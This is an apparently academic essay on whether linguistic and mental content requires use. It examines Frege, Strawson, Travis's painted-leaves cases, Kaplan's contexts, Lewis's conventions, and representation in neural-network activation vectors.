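# Whether Content Requires Use, for Predicates and for Internal States

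## What is being asked, and four meanings of "use"

Words are about things, and on most accounts so are thoughts, perceptions and some brain states. The content of a word or inner state is what it is about, and philosophers have long disagreed over where content comes from. Some hold that a mark on paper or a pattern of firing neurons has content because it is used, by speakers in the first case and by other parts of the organism in the second. Opponents reply that many things have content even though nobody and nothing has yet used them. The dispute now extends to artificial neural networks, because researchers routinely describe the internal states of these networks as representing things.

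This section starts with three examples. The first is the English predicate "is green". The second is a grammatical English sentence that nobody will ever speak or write. Writing one down here would disqualify it, but such sentences must exist. If a sentence joins ten clauses, each chosen from a thousand options, there are 10^30 possible sentences, and ten billion people each producing one a second would need about three trillion years to get through them. The third is a vector inside a language model, which is one of the lists of numbers the model computes between receiving text and producing the next word.

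The question is what could make any of these about anything. For "is green", the obvious candidate is English speakers' habit of applying it to grass and limes but not to snow. Speakers have no such habit for the unspoken sentence as a whole, though they do have habits for its words and for the grammar that joins them. No community speaks in vectors, so the candidates for the vector are what causes it, how it relates to other vectors, and what the network does with it next.

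Whether content requires use is a metasemantic question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* distinguishes two inquiries that often share a name. A semantic theory states what the expressions of a language mean, while a metasemantic theory states the facts that give them those meanings. The entry illustrates the difference with an anthropologist who records a community's table manners and another who asks how any set of manners comes to govern a community.

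### "True" and "true of"

The predicate "is green" is neither true nor false, whether or not anyone is using it. A truth value, true or false, belongs to complete sentences, statements or thoughts; "Kyiv is a city", for instance, has the value true. A predicate is an expression that yields a sentence when combined with a name, as "is a city" does with "Kyiv". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* (2010) sets out the view of the logician Gottlob Frege, who treated predicates as incomplete expressions that stand for functions. The function for "is a city" returns true for the object Kyiv and false for Mount Everest, but it returns no value without an object.

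A predicate by itself can have an extension, the set of things it is true of. The extension of "is green" is {x : x is green}, which includes limes but not snowflakes. In *Notes on the Theory of Reference* (1953), W. V. Quine gave parallel patterns for a sentence's being true and a predicate's being true of something. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. "Green" is true of every green thing and nothing else. Someone who shouts "Green!" at a traffic light does convey something true or false, but only because the word is short for the statement that the light is green.

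Two questions remain. The first is whether "is green" has an extension even when no one is using it, and the second is whether sentences containing it have truth values even when no one is using them. The questions are connected because a simple sentence is true exactly when the thing it names belongs to the predicate's extension. Anyone who denies that an unused sentence has a truth value must therefore either deny that its parts refer or apply to things when unused or hold, with P. F. Strawson, that only a use of a sentence is true or false.

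Quine added the qualification that a string of letters is true only in a language, because the same string could by coincidence be a true statement of English and a false one of Frisian. He regarded the point as superficial, and it does not make the colour of snow depend on how people talk. But it gives those who think content requires use a starting point, since the shape of the letters cannot be what makes a string English rather than Frisian.

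A predicate's content is also more than its extension. Suppose every animal with a heart has kidneys, and every animal with kidneys has a heart. Then "has a heart" and "has kidneys" have the same extension, yet a person can believe that all animals with hearts have hearts without having any view about their kidneys. If somebody had painted one more fence green, "is green" would have had a different extension but the same meaning. One standard treatment therefore identifies the content of a predicate with a rule that gives, for each way the world might be, the things the predicate would be true of.

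Some expressions have a content in this sense only on a particular occasion. "I am cold" is about nobody in particular until someone says it. Before then, the words have a rule that determines their content in each context, which the philosopher David Kaplan called their character. Hardly anyone disputes that "I", "here" and "now" depend on an occasion in this way, but philosophers disagree about how many other expressions do, and whether words like "green" are among them.

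### Contents and vehicles

The content of a representation is what it is about, and the representation can be accurate or inaccurate because of this content. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, distinguishes contents that correspond to a whole state of affairs, such as that it is raining here now, from contents that could only be part of one, such as the property of being green, which is the content of the concept green. Strictly, only whole contents are accurate or inaccurate, and a partial content like green matters because of what it adds to them.

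The vehicle of a content is the physical or mathematical item that has that content. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Frances Egan illustrates the difference between vehicle and content with an adding machine. When someone enters 2 and 3, the machine goes into two physical states that together cause another. One mapping groups the physical states into numerals, and a second takes the numerals to numbers. The machine adds if, under these mappings, the states for n and m always cause the state for n + m. The causal relations hold only among the vehicles, not among the numbers they represent.

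In a neural network the vehicle is usually an activation vector, the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes for a given input. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a toy case with lists of two numbers, where real models use thousands. It illustrates a popular hypothesis on which a network encodes several concepts at once by adding up one vector for each. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then the encoding of "dogs jump" is

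[2.0, −0.3] + [0.6, 1.8] = [2.6, 1.5].

The vehicle is [2.6, 1.5], and its content, if the hypothesis is right, concerns dogs and jumping. Arithmetic alone does not determine that content, because the same vector is the sum of [2.6, 0] and [0, 1.5], and of infinitely many other pairs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) list candidates for what does determine it: the vector's relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles. They also warn that researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for the vehicle (a direction among the vectors) and sometimes for the content (the Golden Gate Bridge).

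"Representation" has a loose sense and a strict one. Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the loose sense, used in machine learning, as any internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. Philosophers usually also require that the state play the right kind of role in the system and that something determine what it stands for. Landau and Keren accept the loose sense, but they criticize people for drawing conclusions about representation in the strict sense from evidence for it only in the loose sense.

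### Four meanings of "use"

Use on an occasion is a particular speaker using an expression at a particular time for a particular purpose, as when a decorator holds up a tin of paint and says "This one is green". Established use is the pattern in how a community uses an expression. For example, English speakers have long called limes green and corrected children who call them blue.

Assertion is the act of putting a content forward as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* contrasts "There is beer in the fridge", which a speaker would typically use to inform someone, with "Is there a beer in the fridge?", which a speaker would use to ask. The two differ in force but can share the same content, as Geach (1965) insisted in *Assertion*. Assertion needs separate treatment because, as an earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry (2015) reports, philosophers often take it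 to be the use of language that matters most to meaning.

In downstream use, which involves no speaker, an internal state affects later processing or behaviour in a way that fits the state's supposed content. For example, a passing fly puts part of a frog's brain into a certain state, and that state triggers the tongue. The mechanism that takes the state as input and acts on it is the state's consumer. Martínez points out that a tree has no consumer for its rings. An onlooker can work out the tree's age from them, but no part of the tree responds to them as a record of age.

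These meanings overlap. Asserting a sentence is one way of using it on an occasion, so anyone who thinks a sentence has content only if someone asserts it must also think it has content only if someone uses it on an occasion. The reverse does not hold, because people also use sentences to ask, joke and suppose. Established use consists of many occasions, but it may extend to a sentence no one has used, if its words and grammar are already in use.

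But a person can usually accept one dependence claim and reject the others without inconsistency. A lexicographer might hold that the practice of English speakers gives "is green" its extension, and that this extension includes a lime nobody has ever spoken of. Someone who gives more weight to context might reply that the predicate divides things into green and not green only when a speaker has a purpose, but allow that the purpose may be to ask a question. A neuroscientist might hold that a pattern of firing represents motion only if later processing acts on it, and still believe that a letter in a locked drawer keeps its content.

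### Fixing a content and keeping it

"Content requires use" can mean that past use gave an item its content, or that the content lasts only as long as the use does. Early theories of mental content already relied on this distinction. Egan mentions a proposal by Fred Dretske on which an inner state comes to mean cat during a learning period in which only cats cause it. If a large rat on a dark night later causes the state, that counts as mistaking the rat for a cat, because the learning period has already fixed the content.

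Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment suggests the opposite. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. He has the present organisation of an ordinary person but none of the history. Landau and Keren explain that theories that ground content in evolutionary history must deny that Swampman's inner states are about anything. Nicholas Shea, who has developed a more relaxed theory of this type, accepts this only for Swampman's first moment. On his theory, Swampman's states can acquire content once he interacts with his surroundings and feedback stabilises what works.

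An inscription in a language whose last reader has died is the reverse of the Swampman case, because it has a history of use but no present use. It has content if content requires only past use, but not if content requires current use, so the claim that content requires use must specify when the use occurs.

### Information, usability and use inside a system

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actual use of an internal state from three weaker conditions. A state carries information about something if it depends on that thing statistically. The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals. The texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat searching for food, but becomes useful if the rat starts looking for a place to climb out. The information is in a usable format if later stages of processing could extract it. Researchers commonly test this with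 a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the internal states. The state is actually used if it has a causal effect on what happens downstream.

Any of these can be present without the next. Signals leaving the retina carry information the animal needs about which object is in view, but that information becomes easy to extract only after several more stages of processing. Wall texture may be easy to extract but of no interest. A state may hold exactly the right information in a convenient format while nothing downstream responds to it.

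Baker and colleagues build three notions of representation from these aspects. Under the most permissive, any state that carries information is a representation, so heart rate represents excitement, and each layer of a network represents the network's input. This notion is enough for studying the mathematical properties of encodings, and it ties internal states to measurable facts about the world. But it leaves no room for error. People who put on glasses that flip the image reach to the wrong side of things. Their visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, yet their visual states carry as much information as before. The notion also doesn't give a state one definite content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, all at once.

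That is a serious shortfall if content is what makes a state accurate or inaccurate. A notion of representation that does not allow for error can identify possible vehicles, but it does not yet give them contents. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accordingly lists the possibility of misrepresentation as a separate criterion, alongside information and use, for when a network's state represents something.

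The intermediate notion counts a state as a representation if its information is relevant to the system's goals and in a format that something downstream could act on. It supports explanations of how a system might work. It also explains why a brain has many stages of vision even though processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The later stages put the information into a form that the rest of the brain can use. The notion also allows for error. If a brain region's job is to detect faces, its response to an electrical outlet is a false alarm, whereas on the bare informational view the response correctly represents "face or outlet". But the researcher decides what the region's job is and chooses the decoder that defines "usable", and the notion offers no way to settle disagreements about either. It also counts states that do nothing, because it requires only that their information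 could be used.

On the strictest notion of use, a representation must contribute to what the system does. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of its brain carry information about the direction, but only those that contribute to the judgement count. The evidence comes chiefly from interventions, in which researchers deliberately change an internal state to see what changes later. For example, altering activity in the motion area known as MT alters the monkey's decisions. Researchers can use interventions to learn how a system works and to trace a particular error, such as a hand closing on empty air, to the state that caused it. But knowing what a state does doesn't necessarily settle what it is about. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the strike at prey, and they still argue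 over whether its content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving object". The effect must also fit the supposed content, because something with no content, such as a stroke, could affect the frog's strike too.

The strict notion also excludes cases that some theorists would like to keep. For example, someone might memorise a foreign phrase by sound alone. At first the stored pattern hardly affects how they respond to the spoken language, but after some months of lessons it does. On the strict notion, the pattern did not represent the phrase's meaning until then, though the intermediate notion can count it as useful material for learning.

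Baker and colleagues think the three notions serve different projects and do not rank them. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster to mark which notion they think with and which they publish with. Nobody reported publishing with a stricter notion than they think with, and some reported publishing with a looser one. The poll was informal, but it fits the worry that claims about representation often go beyond the evidence for use.

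Whether the debate has any substance also depends on what counts as a user. For Baker and colleagues, the user of a state is whatever process or entity the state feeds into and that performs the task in question. It may be a brain region, the whole animal or an outsider, such as a scientist who reads a scan. If outsiders count, the requirement that a state have a user is very easy to meet, since even tree rings meet it when a forester reads them. The requirement is interesting only if the user must belong to the same system as the state.

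### The claims to be tested

1. A predicate has an extension only relative to an occasion on which a speaker uses it.
2. A predicate or sentence has content only if someone, at some time, uses that very expression.
3. A predicate or sentence has content only if some community has an established use for its words and for the constructions that join them.
4. A sentence has content only if speakers assert it or assert other sentences built from the same parts.
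5. An internal state has content only if a consumer within the same system takes it as input and acts on it.
6. An internal state has content at a given time only if the system containing it is able to use the state at that time.
7. An activation vector represents a property only if changing the vector changes the network's later processing in a way that fits that property.
8. An activation vector in a language model has content only if that content at some point shows in the text the model produces.

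## Whether a predicate has an extension apart from an occasion

On Frege's account, a predicate such as "is green" stands for a function that returns true for some objects, which make up the predicate's extension, and false for the rest. The function takes only an object as input, so its value for that object doesn't depend on who is speaking, to whom, or why. If "is green" stands for such a function, it has its extension whether or not anyone is talking about colours.

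Frege also required concepts to have sharp boundaries, so the function must return an answer for every object. That makes sense in arithmetic, where 7 is prime and 8 is not, whoever asks. Paul Pietroski points out in *Concepts, Meanings and Truth* that Frege was mainly concerned with invented languages and proofs in arithmetic. English speakers never adopted a definition of "green" that covers every object. The best-known argument against a standing extension starts from an object that is hard to classify.

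### Strawson on expressions and their uses

An earlier challenge came from P. F. Strawson's "On Referring" (1950), which attacked Bertrand Russell's theory of phrases like "the king of France". According to Russell, "The king of France is wise" means that there is exactly one king of France and he is wise, so today it is false. Strawson thought Russell had confused a sentence with its use. Someone who said "The king of France is wise" under Louis XIV and someone who said it under Louis XV were talking about different men, so one could have been right and the other wrong. Strawson wrote that referring is "something that someone can use an expression to do" (quoted in Cohen 2008, *Strawson*). Likewise, people use a sentence to say something true or false, but the sentence itself is neither. The sentence does have a meaning by itself, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick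 Strawson* explains as, roughly, rules for what a use of it amounts to in different circumstances.

In Strawson's example, only the king changes between the two reigns. "Is wise" contributes the same thing both times, and each statement is true if the king in question is one of the wise. The example therefore doesn't support the claim that a predicate is true of things only when someone uses it. Strawson gave subject and predicate different tasks, picking something out and attributing something to it, and his argument is about picking out.

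Even there, the variation may come from a hidden reference to the present. Russell replied that Strawson's argument would have collapsed if the example had contained "in 1905" instead of "present". Cohen thinks Russell may well be right, because Strawson relies so often on words like "I" and "this". "The king of France in 1700 was wise" is about Louis XIV no matter who says it or when.

Strawson's view also seems to allow an expression to have a function while nobody is using it, as an idle tool does. Donnellan (1966), who makes this comparison in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, thinks this is a mistake about phrases like "Smith's murderer". Someone who finds Smith's body may say "Smith's murderer is insane", meaning whoever did it. Someone watching Jones behave oddly at his trial for the murder may use the same sentence to talk about Jones. If Smith killed himself, the first speaker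 has called nobody insane, but the second has still called Jones insane. The sentence alone does not determine which way the phrase is used.

"Is insane", however, has the same function in both remarks, so the comparison with tools might work for predicates even if it fails for descriptions. A corkscrew in a drawer is still for pulling corks, and "is green" in a dictionary is still for calling things green. But having a function is different from having an extension. The philosopher Charles Travis (1996), in *Meaning's Role in Truth*, accepts that predicates have a function in virtue of their meaning but denies that this gives them an extension.

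### The painted leaves

Travis's most discussed example is a story that Kennedy and McNally (2008) quote in *Color, Context, and Compositionality*. Pia's Japanese maple has russet leaves. Thinking that leaves should be green, she paints them and says, "The leaves are green now." Travis counts this as true. Then a botanist phones, looking for green leaves for a study of leaf chemistry. Pia says that the leaves on her tree are green and offers them, and this time Travis counts what she says as false. In a common retelling, she makes the true remark to a photographer who needs green leaves for a picture.

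*Meaning's Role in Truth* has a similar story about a squash ball. Jones wants to know what shape the ball takes as it rebounds. At the moment of impact Pia says "The ball is round", which is false because the ball has squashed into an oval. Fiona, who has never seen the game and can make out only a blur, asks what shape the ball is. Alf says "The ball is round", and this is true, because a squash ball is not shaped like a tiny rugby ball. Travis thinks both speakers use "round" with its ordinary meaning, which makes the word suitable for calling things round but doesn't settle whether a round ball counts as round while it is briefly oval. He concludes in a footnote that there is no particular set of "those things the words are true of".

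The argument can take the following form:

1. What Pia tells the photographer is true, and what she tells the botanist is false.
2. She is talking about the same leaves, in the same condition, both times.
3. Her words have the same meaning both times.
4. If meaning and the condition of the leaves settled whether "green" is true of them, remarks alike in both respects would have the same truth value.
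5. So meaning and the condition of the leaves do not settle whether "green" is true of them.
6. The missing factor is the occasion on which someone speaks.
7. Other predicates and other objects are like "green" and the leaves.
8. So meaning and the world together fix no extension for a predicate without an occasion.

Premise 2 is the easiest to defend. Rothschild and Segal's *Indexical Predicates* describes a case that avoids the worries that the leaves changed between the two remarks, or that "the leaves" meant the painted surface in one and the whole leaf in the other. A greengrocer sells a watermelon with green skin and red flesh and tells a customer, "It's red." An artist has the same melon on a desk next to a red apple and says of the melon, "It's not red." In both remarks "it" refers to the whole melon. The two people could even speak at the same moment if the artist worked in the shop.

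### Whether the second remark is false

Premise 1 is less secure. Kennedy and McNally report Mark Sainsbury's suggestion that "green" is unspecific enough for both of Pia's remarks to be true. On this view, the botanist can complain that Pia misled him about how the leaves came to be green, but not that she said something false. Kennedy and McNally accept this kind of explanation for another of Travis's examples, in which someone says there is milk in the fridge when there is only a puddle of it at the bottom. But they and all the native speakers they consulted found it very hard to deny that Pia's answer to the botanist is false.

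Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore have a more general reason for resisting premise 1: they think every use of a sentence shares a minimal content, and that speakers usually say much more than this. *Liberating Content*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates the view with "It's raining". Two people who say this at the same time in different cities express the same minimal content, although what each of them says may differ. On this view, "The leaves are green" has the same minimal content, and so the same truth value, in both of Pia's conversations, and the difference lies in what else she told the botanist.

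*Radical and Moderate Pragmatics*, an earlier paper by Cappelen and Lepore, examines the case against such contents. A simple theory might say that "This kettle is black" is true if and only if that kettle is black. Travis asks whether that condition holds of a sooty aluminium kettle, a painted one, or an iron one glowing from heat. Adding detail doesn't help, because if the kettle must be black on its surface, someone can still ask how much of the surface must be black, and whether to wash it first. Cappelen and Lepore regard such questions as irrelevant to semantics. Their policy is also to let context affect truth conditions only where the form of the words or the grammar requires it, as with "that" and "I".

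Travis would reply that "the leaves are green" can't settle the matter when it appears in the theory, because it can be understood there in the same two ways as when Pia says it. The minimalist can answer that a condition may be definite even if nobody can tell whether it holds. For example, many people know what "prime" means without knowing whether some enormous number is prime.

But further calculation would settle the case of the number. The botanist and the photographer could agree on every fact about the paint and the pigment and still not know whether the leaves are in the one true extension of "green". Established use doesn't settle it either, since speakers call such leaves green for some purposes and refuse to for others. If the extension does include or exclude the leaves, the minimalist must explain why. Rothschild and Segal point out that Cappelen and Lepore do not give the extension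 of any term. They also object that under minimalism speakers' judgements of truth no longer count as evidence, so it is hard to see how anyone could test a theory of meaning. Minimalists can therefore keep a single extension for "green", but at present nobody can use minimalism to find out what that extension contains.

### Whether "green" has one meaning

Kennedy and McNally reject premise 3. They think "green" is ambiguous between an adjective that comes in degrees and one that doesn't. The first describes the colour an object shows, so it applies to the painted leaves. The second applies to things whose colour is non-accidentally connected with another property that matters, so it applies to a leaf that is green because of its chemistry but not to a painted one. If this is right, Pia's two remarks use "green" with different meanings, as a banker and an angler might use "bank", and so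 they don't show that one meaning has two extensions.

Kennedy and McNally's evidence comes from sentences that leave out a repeated word, which must normally have the same sense in both places. Suppose leaf A and leaf B are exactly the same shade, but A is painted and B grew that way. "Leaf A is green but leaf B isn't" then sounds plainly false. If instead B is painted and A grew that way, the sentence has a true reading. So "green" can mean naturally green, or green to look at, but apparently not painted green. Kennedy and McNally think that an unlimited dependence on context would predict the "painted green" reading too.

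Daniel Rothschild suggested a case that might supply it. An artist has painted grey paper leaves to match some real ones, and the wind has mixed the two piles. She might hold up a painted leaf A and a real leaf B and tell her assistant, "Leaf A is green but leaf B isn't." Kennedy and McNally are not sure they hear this as true, and add that if it is, the artist is using colour to classify things, much as the botanist does.

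Limits of this kind don't refute Travis, whose argument needs only some variation within a single meaning. A full inventory of meanings, each with a fixed extension, would refute him. Kennedy and McNally don't quite offer one, because they allow further choices about how to measure greenness within the meaning of "green" that comes in degrees, and they accept that hidden contextual elements explain some other variation. They also need separate explanations for the milk and for the squash ball, where "round" might describe either a momentary or a lasting shape. The painted leaves may well involve an ambiguity, but that doesn't show that the kettle does.

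One can also deny premise 3 by finding something in the sentence whose value changes between conversations. Zoltán Szabó proposes that "green" comes with two unspoken variables, for the relevant part of the object and for the things to compare it with. For the photographer, the relevant part is the surface of the leaf, and for the botanist it is the whole leaf. Kennedy and McNally object that the botanist would have the same complaint if Pia had dyed the leaves green all the way through. Rothschild and Segal add the example of a customer who wants red fruit for a dinner party and would accept either apples or blood oranges. The apples are red outside and the oranges inside, so no single part seems to be the relevant one.

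Rothschild and Segal's own proposal is that "red" is itself an indexical, a word like "I" or "that" whose reference depends on context. Their rule is roughly:

x satisfies "is red" in context c if and only if x counts as red by the standards of c.

The melon satisfies "is red" in the shop but not in the studio. "Red" still has a constant meaning, a function from contexts to extensions, and those extensions combine with the meanings of other words in the ordinary way.

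This means the truth conditions of sentences can still be derived from the words in them, but it does not give "red" an extension apart from a context. Rothschild and Segal agree with Travis on that point but disagree with him about whether meaning supplies a rule for getting from a context to an extension. They say their theory does not explain how the standards for redness are set in a conversation, which they regard as a question for psychology.

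Premise 4 is open to a different objection. Kennedy and McNally mention Stefano Predelli's view that a sentence's truth conditions stay fixed but its truth value can vary with the point of evaluation. This would explain how two remarks with the same meaning, made about unchanged leaves, could differ in truth value. But it does little to help anyone who thinks "green" has a single extension, because whether the leaves belong to that extension would still depend on the point of evaluation.

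### Why the occasion, and how far the argument reaches

Travis argues for premise 6 by elimination. Speakers should call something round only if it is round, and he considers what could decide whether Alf kept to that rule. If nothing does, then Alf said nothing true and Pia said nothing false, contrary to the verdicts in the example. If it depends on how the person judging thinks of roundness, then two people could disagree about Alf's statement and both be right, and anyone who changed which shapes they counted as round would also have to change their mind about what Alf said. Travis concludes that it depends on the circumstances in which Alf spoke. The argument is persuasive if premise 5 is granted, but a minimalist would say that the meaning of "round" decides the matter.

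Premise 7 has less support. Travis states that most English sentences behave like "The ball is round", but does not argue for this at length in the same paper. He adds that even a squash ball at rest probably has a small dent where the dot is, so whether it is round also depends on what one counts. But "is a prime number" is much harder to treat in this way. The case of the painted leaves also doesn't show that everything is a doubtful case of green. Some things may count as green on every reasonable understanding of the word, others on none, and the rest, including the painted leaves, only on some. Frege's function has to return an answer for this last group too, and the argument suggests that meaning alone doesn't provide one. Showing that there are no undisputed cases would take a separate argument.

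Perhaps a predicate has one basic extension, which people stretch when they need to. Rothschild and Segal consider the idea that red things, literally speaking, are those whose visible surface is mostly red. They call it a bet on future studies of language and the brain, and know of no evidence for it. John Collins, in *The Dynamic Lexicon in a Truth-Conditional Framework*, uses the word "book" to argue against basic extensions. The answer to "How many books have you written?" may or may not include edited collections and unpublished manuscripts. Printed books came before e-books, but Collins thinks it is a fallacy to infer that the printed kind is basic to what the word means now. Someone who reads mostly on a screen might find e-books more familiar.

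Kennedy and McNally offer evidence that "green" on its own doesn't have a sense that covers everything green in any way at all. Such a sense would give the word an extension without our having to choose which way of being green counts. Suppose traffic signal A has a black body and a glowing red light, while traffic signal B has a red body and a glowing green light. It is odd to say "Traffic signal A is red, and so is traffic signal B." If "red" could mean red in one way or another, the sentence should sound fine.

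All of this is consistent with Quine's formula that "green" is true of green things and nothing else. Collins describes Peter Ludlow's proposal to do semantics with clauses like this, which use an ordinary word to state what that word is true of, without assigning it a set. If speakers have left open what counts as flat, the statement that "flat" is true of flat things leaves it open too. A theorist can therefore accept the formula on every occasion without supposing that a single set of flat things applies on all of them.

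### Sentences at contexts where nobody speaks

Dependence on context is not the same as dependence on someone's speaking. David Kaplan's theory of indexicals makes this clear, because it separates an utterance from a sentence taken at a context. An utterance is an event, and somebody has to produce it. A context, in the standard formal model that Briciu (2018) describes, is a sequence containing an agent, a time, a place and a possible world:

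c = ⟨a, t, p, w⟩.

Kaplan notes that for words like "I", "here" and "now", the agent apparently has to be at the place at the time, but does not have to say anything.

The sentence "I am not uttering anything" is true at a context c, with agent a, time t and world w, if and only if a is uttering nothing at t in w. If a is Pia and t is three in the morning, when she is silently asleep, the sentence is true at c, even though anyone who said it aloud would be wrong. Its truth depends on a context, because "I" has no referent without one, but it doesn't depend on an utterance.

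Logic gives another reason to distinguish the two. The argument "The light is green, so the light is green" should be valid. But speaking takes time, and the light could change between the premise and the conclusion. Logicians therefore evaluate both sentences at a single context, although no one could utter both at once. Gaifman (2008), in *Contextual Logic with Modalities for Time and Space*, likewise prefers abstract occurrences of sentences to the concrete sounds and marks that people produce.

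Kaplan also considers how a content is evaluated once a context has fixed it. Suppose he points at Paul and says, "He now lives in Princeton." If Paul had moved to Santa Monica the week before, what Kaplan said would have been false. That depends on where Paul would have been living, not on whether anyone in that situation would have been pointing at him or talking about him.

The same approach could apply to "green" if contexts included a standard s for what counts as green. "The leaves are green" is then true at a context in Pia's garden if s is visible colour, and false if s is natural pigment, even if Pia never says a word. The predicate would have one extension for each standard, and none would depend on anyone using the predicate on an occasion.

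Rothschild and Segal say that a context is "an ordered pair of an utterance and the rest of the universe". They also point out that explaining how "red" gets an extension in a context is hard, as it is for "that". It is easy to say who the agent is in a context where nobody speaks, but harder to say what "that" refers to if nobody is pointing at anything or has anything in mind. Similarly, in a garden with no one in it, there may be no reason to pick one standard of greenness over another. But a theorist can stipulate a standard and ask what "green" is true of by that standard.

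To resist this, Travis would have to deny that any such list of factors is enough. He has reason to, since what counts as "natural pigment" is also open to question. A leaf may have green pigment in only a few cells, or a breeder may have put it there. In *Occasion-Sensitivity*, Travis (2008) holds that words with a fixed meaning may express an indefinite variety of thoughts. If no list of standards could cover this variety, there is no rule that takes a meaning and a context, described in advance, and yields an extension.

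Some philosophers think communication requires a rule that leads from context to content. A listener who knows the language and can see the context can normally work out what a speaker means, and such a rule would explain how. But people might manage by noticing what the speaker is trying to do. For example, the botanist's reason for calling makes it obvious that paint won't help. Even Rothschild and Segal doubt that formal semantics can explain much about how such communication succeeds.

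Even if there is no rule, an extension need not depend on actual speech. Pia is fictional, and nobody ever made either of her remarks. Travis relies on readers' judgements about what she would be saying if she spoke to a photographer or a botanist, so he needs at least some facts about what words would be true of on occasions that never take place. To hold that a predicate has an extension only when somebody actually uses it, he would have to reject those facts, and his own examples too. The examples support the weaker claim that the extension of "green" is relative to an actual or merely possible occasion.

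### Meaning without extension

Noam Chomsky and Paul Pietroski deny more to words than Travis does, but they don't claim that use supplies what is missing. In a passage that Pietroski quotes in *Meaning before Truth* (2005), Chomsky doubts that sentences, or even statements, have truth conditions. He allows them at most something more complex, which he calls "truth indications". On Pietroski's version, the meaning of a sentence limits and guides what people can use it to say truly or falsely. Whether a particular utterance is true depends on that meaning and on many things that no part of the sentence indicates.

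One of Pietroski's examples is "France is hexagonal, and it is a republic". A region can be hexagonal and a state can be a republic, but Pietroski doubts that there is any one thing "France" could stand for that would make the whole sentence true. A defender of extensions might say that "France" is ambiguous, but then it is surprising that "it" can refer back to France without the oddness of the two red traffic signals. The defender might instead say that France is one complicated thing with both a shape and a constitution, but would then have to explain what sort of thing that is and whether knowing the word "France" involves having it in mind.

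Pietroski also thinks a theory of meaning has plenty to explain without assigning extensions. "The millionaire called the senator from Texas" can mean that the senator is from Texas or that the call came from Texas. It can't mean that the millionaire is from Texas, though that would be a sensible thing to say. English speakers know this without instruction. Saying that "called" is true of callings, or "Texas" of Texas, doesn't explain why the sentence has the first two meanings but not the third. Pietroski's explanation is that a verb like "call" introduces an event, and that the grammar lets "from Texas" describe the event or the senator but not the caller.

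In *Concepts, Meanings and Truth*, Pietroski proposes that meanings are instructions for building concepts. The meaning of "book" is an instruction to fetch a concept from a place in memory, which may hold one concept for the objects on a shelf and another for what is written in them. Following the instruction can produce different results, just as following an instruction to fetch a rabbit from a room full of rabbits can. Pietroski thinks that treating a word's meaning as a concept that applies to things is a mistake similar to asking whether the instruction, rather than the rabbit, is male or female. Even the resulting concept may need to be made more precise and complete before the thinker has a thought that is true or false.

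Fregean functions could still describe some of these finished thoughts, since Pietroski takes from Frege the idea that concepts have gaps for other concepts to fill. But moving extensions from words to concepts may not remove the difficulty, because according to *The Work of Charles Travis* (2018), much the same issues arise for thought as for language. If Pia thinks that her leaves are green, someone can still ask whether the thought is about how they look or how they grew.

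Pietroski's view separates meaning from extension, which the dispute over painted leaves tends to conflate. Someone can deny that "green" has an extension apart from an occasion and still accept that it has a meaning apart from one. On Pietroski's account, that meaning is an instruction, which English speakers know even when they are silent. Instructions also combine, so knowing a few thousand words and some grammar gives a speaker meanings for endlessly many sentences that the speaker will never meet.

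## Sentences and predicates that nobody ever uses

English has infinitely many sentences because its grammar puts no limit on their length. "Mia's aunt has a horse" can become "Mia's aunt's aunt has a horse", and so on. For any given length, only finitely many sentences are shorter. So, as the philosopher David Lewis points out in *Meaning Without Use* (1992), all but a finite minority are longer than a hundred words, and almost all are longer than a million. At 200 words a minute, a trillion-word sentence would take about 9,500 years to read aloud.

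Unused sentences are a problem for the view that established use fixes meaning. If a sentence gets its meaning from how a community uses it, a sentence the community never uses should have no meaning, and so no truth value. Almost all English sentences would then be meaningless. Yet a trillion-word sentence that repeats "Snow is white", joined by "and", would seem plainly true.

### Conventions of truthfulness and trust

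Lewis's own theory of meaning faced this problem. It treats a language L as a function from strings of sounds or marks to truth conditions, for example

L("Snow is white") = the condition that snow is white.

L is a function that assigns truth conditions to strings. Those strings are the sentences of L, and a sentence is true in L if its condition holds. There are a great many such functions, including one that assigns "Snow is white" the condition that pigs fly and another that assigns truth conditions to rows of punctuation marks. Reiland (2025) describes them as possible languages in *Meaningfulness, Conventions, and Rules*. Lewis wanted to know what makes one of them the actual language of a community.

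His answer was that a population uses L if and only if its members are, by convention, truthful and trusting in L. People are truthful in L if they avoid uttering sentences of L that are not true in L, and trusting in L if they expect others to be truthful in L.

For Lewis, a convention is a regularity like driving on the left. Drivers keep left because they expect others to, and they would rather everyone kept left than nearly everyone. Keeping right would have worked just as well. Lewis also required all this to be common knowledge, as Staudacher (2010) explains in *Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms*. Tyler Burge objected that a community might believe that God gave it the only possible language. Its members would not know that any alternative existed, but their words would still have meaning. Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, thinks Lewis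 should drop the requirement of an alternative.

Suppose Mia says "It's raining" because she believes it is, and Tom believes her and takes an umbrella. They are relying on a language in which the sentence is true when it is raining. On Lewis's theory, people use a language as a whole rather than one sentence at a time. If the language English speakers use includes the trillion-word sentence about snow, that sentence has a truth condition even though nobody will ever say it.

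Stephen Schiffer pointed out that the convention doesn't determine which function that is. Let L1 be English as a linguist would describe it. Let L2 agree with L1 on every sentence that anyone might utter or expect to hear, but assign the trillion-word sentence the condition that pigs fly. The sentence is true in L1 and false in L2, but nobody utters it or expects to hear it, so English speakers are exactly as truthful and trusting in L2 as in L1.

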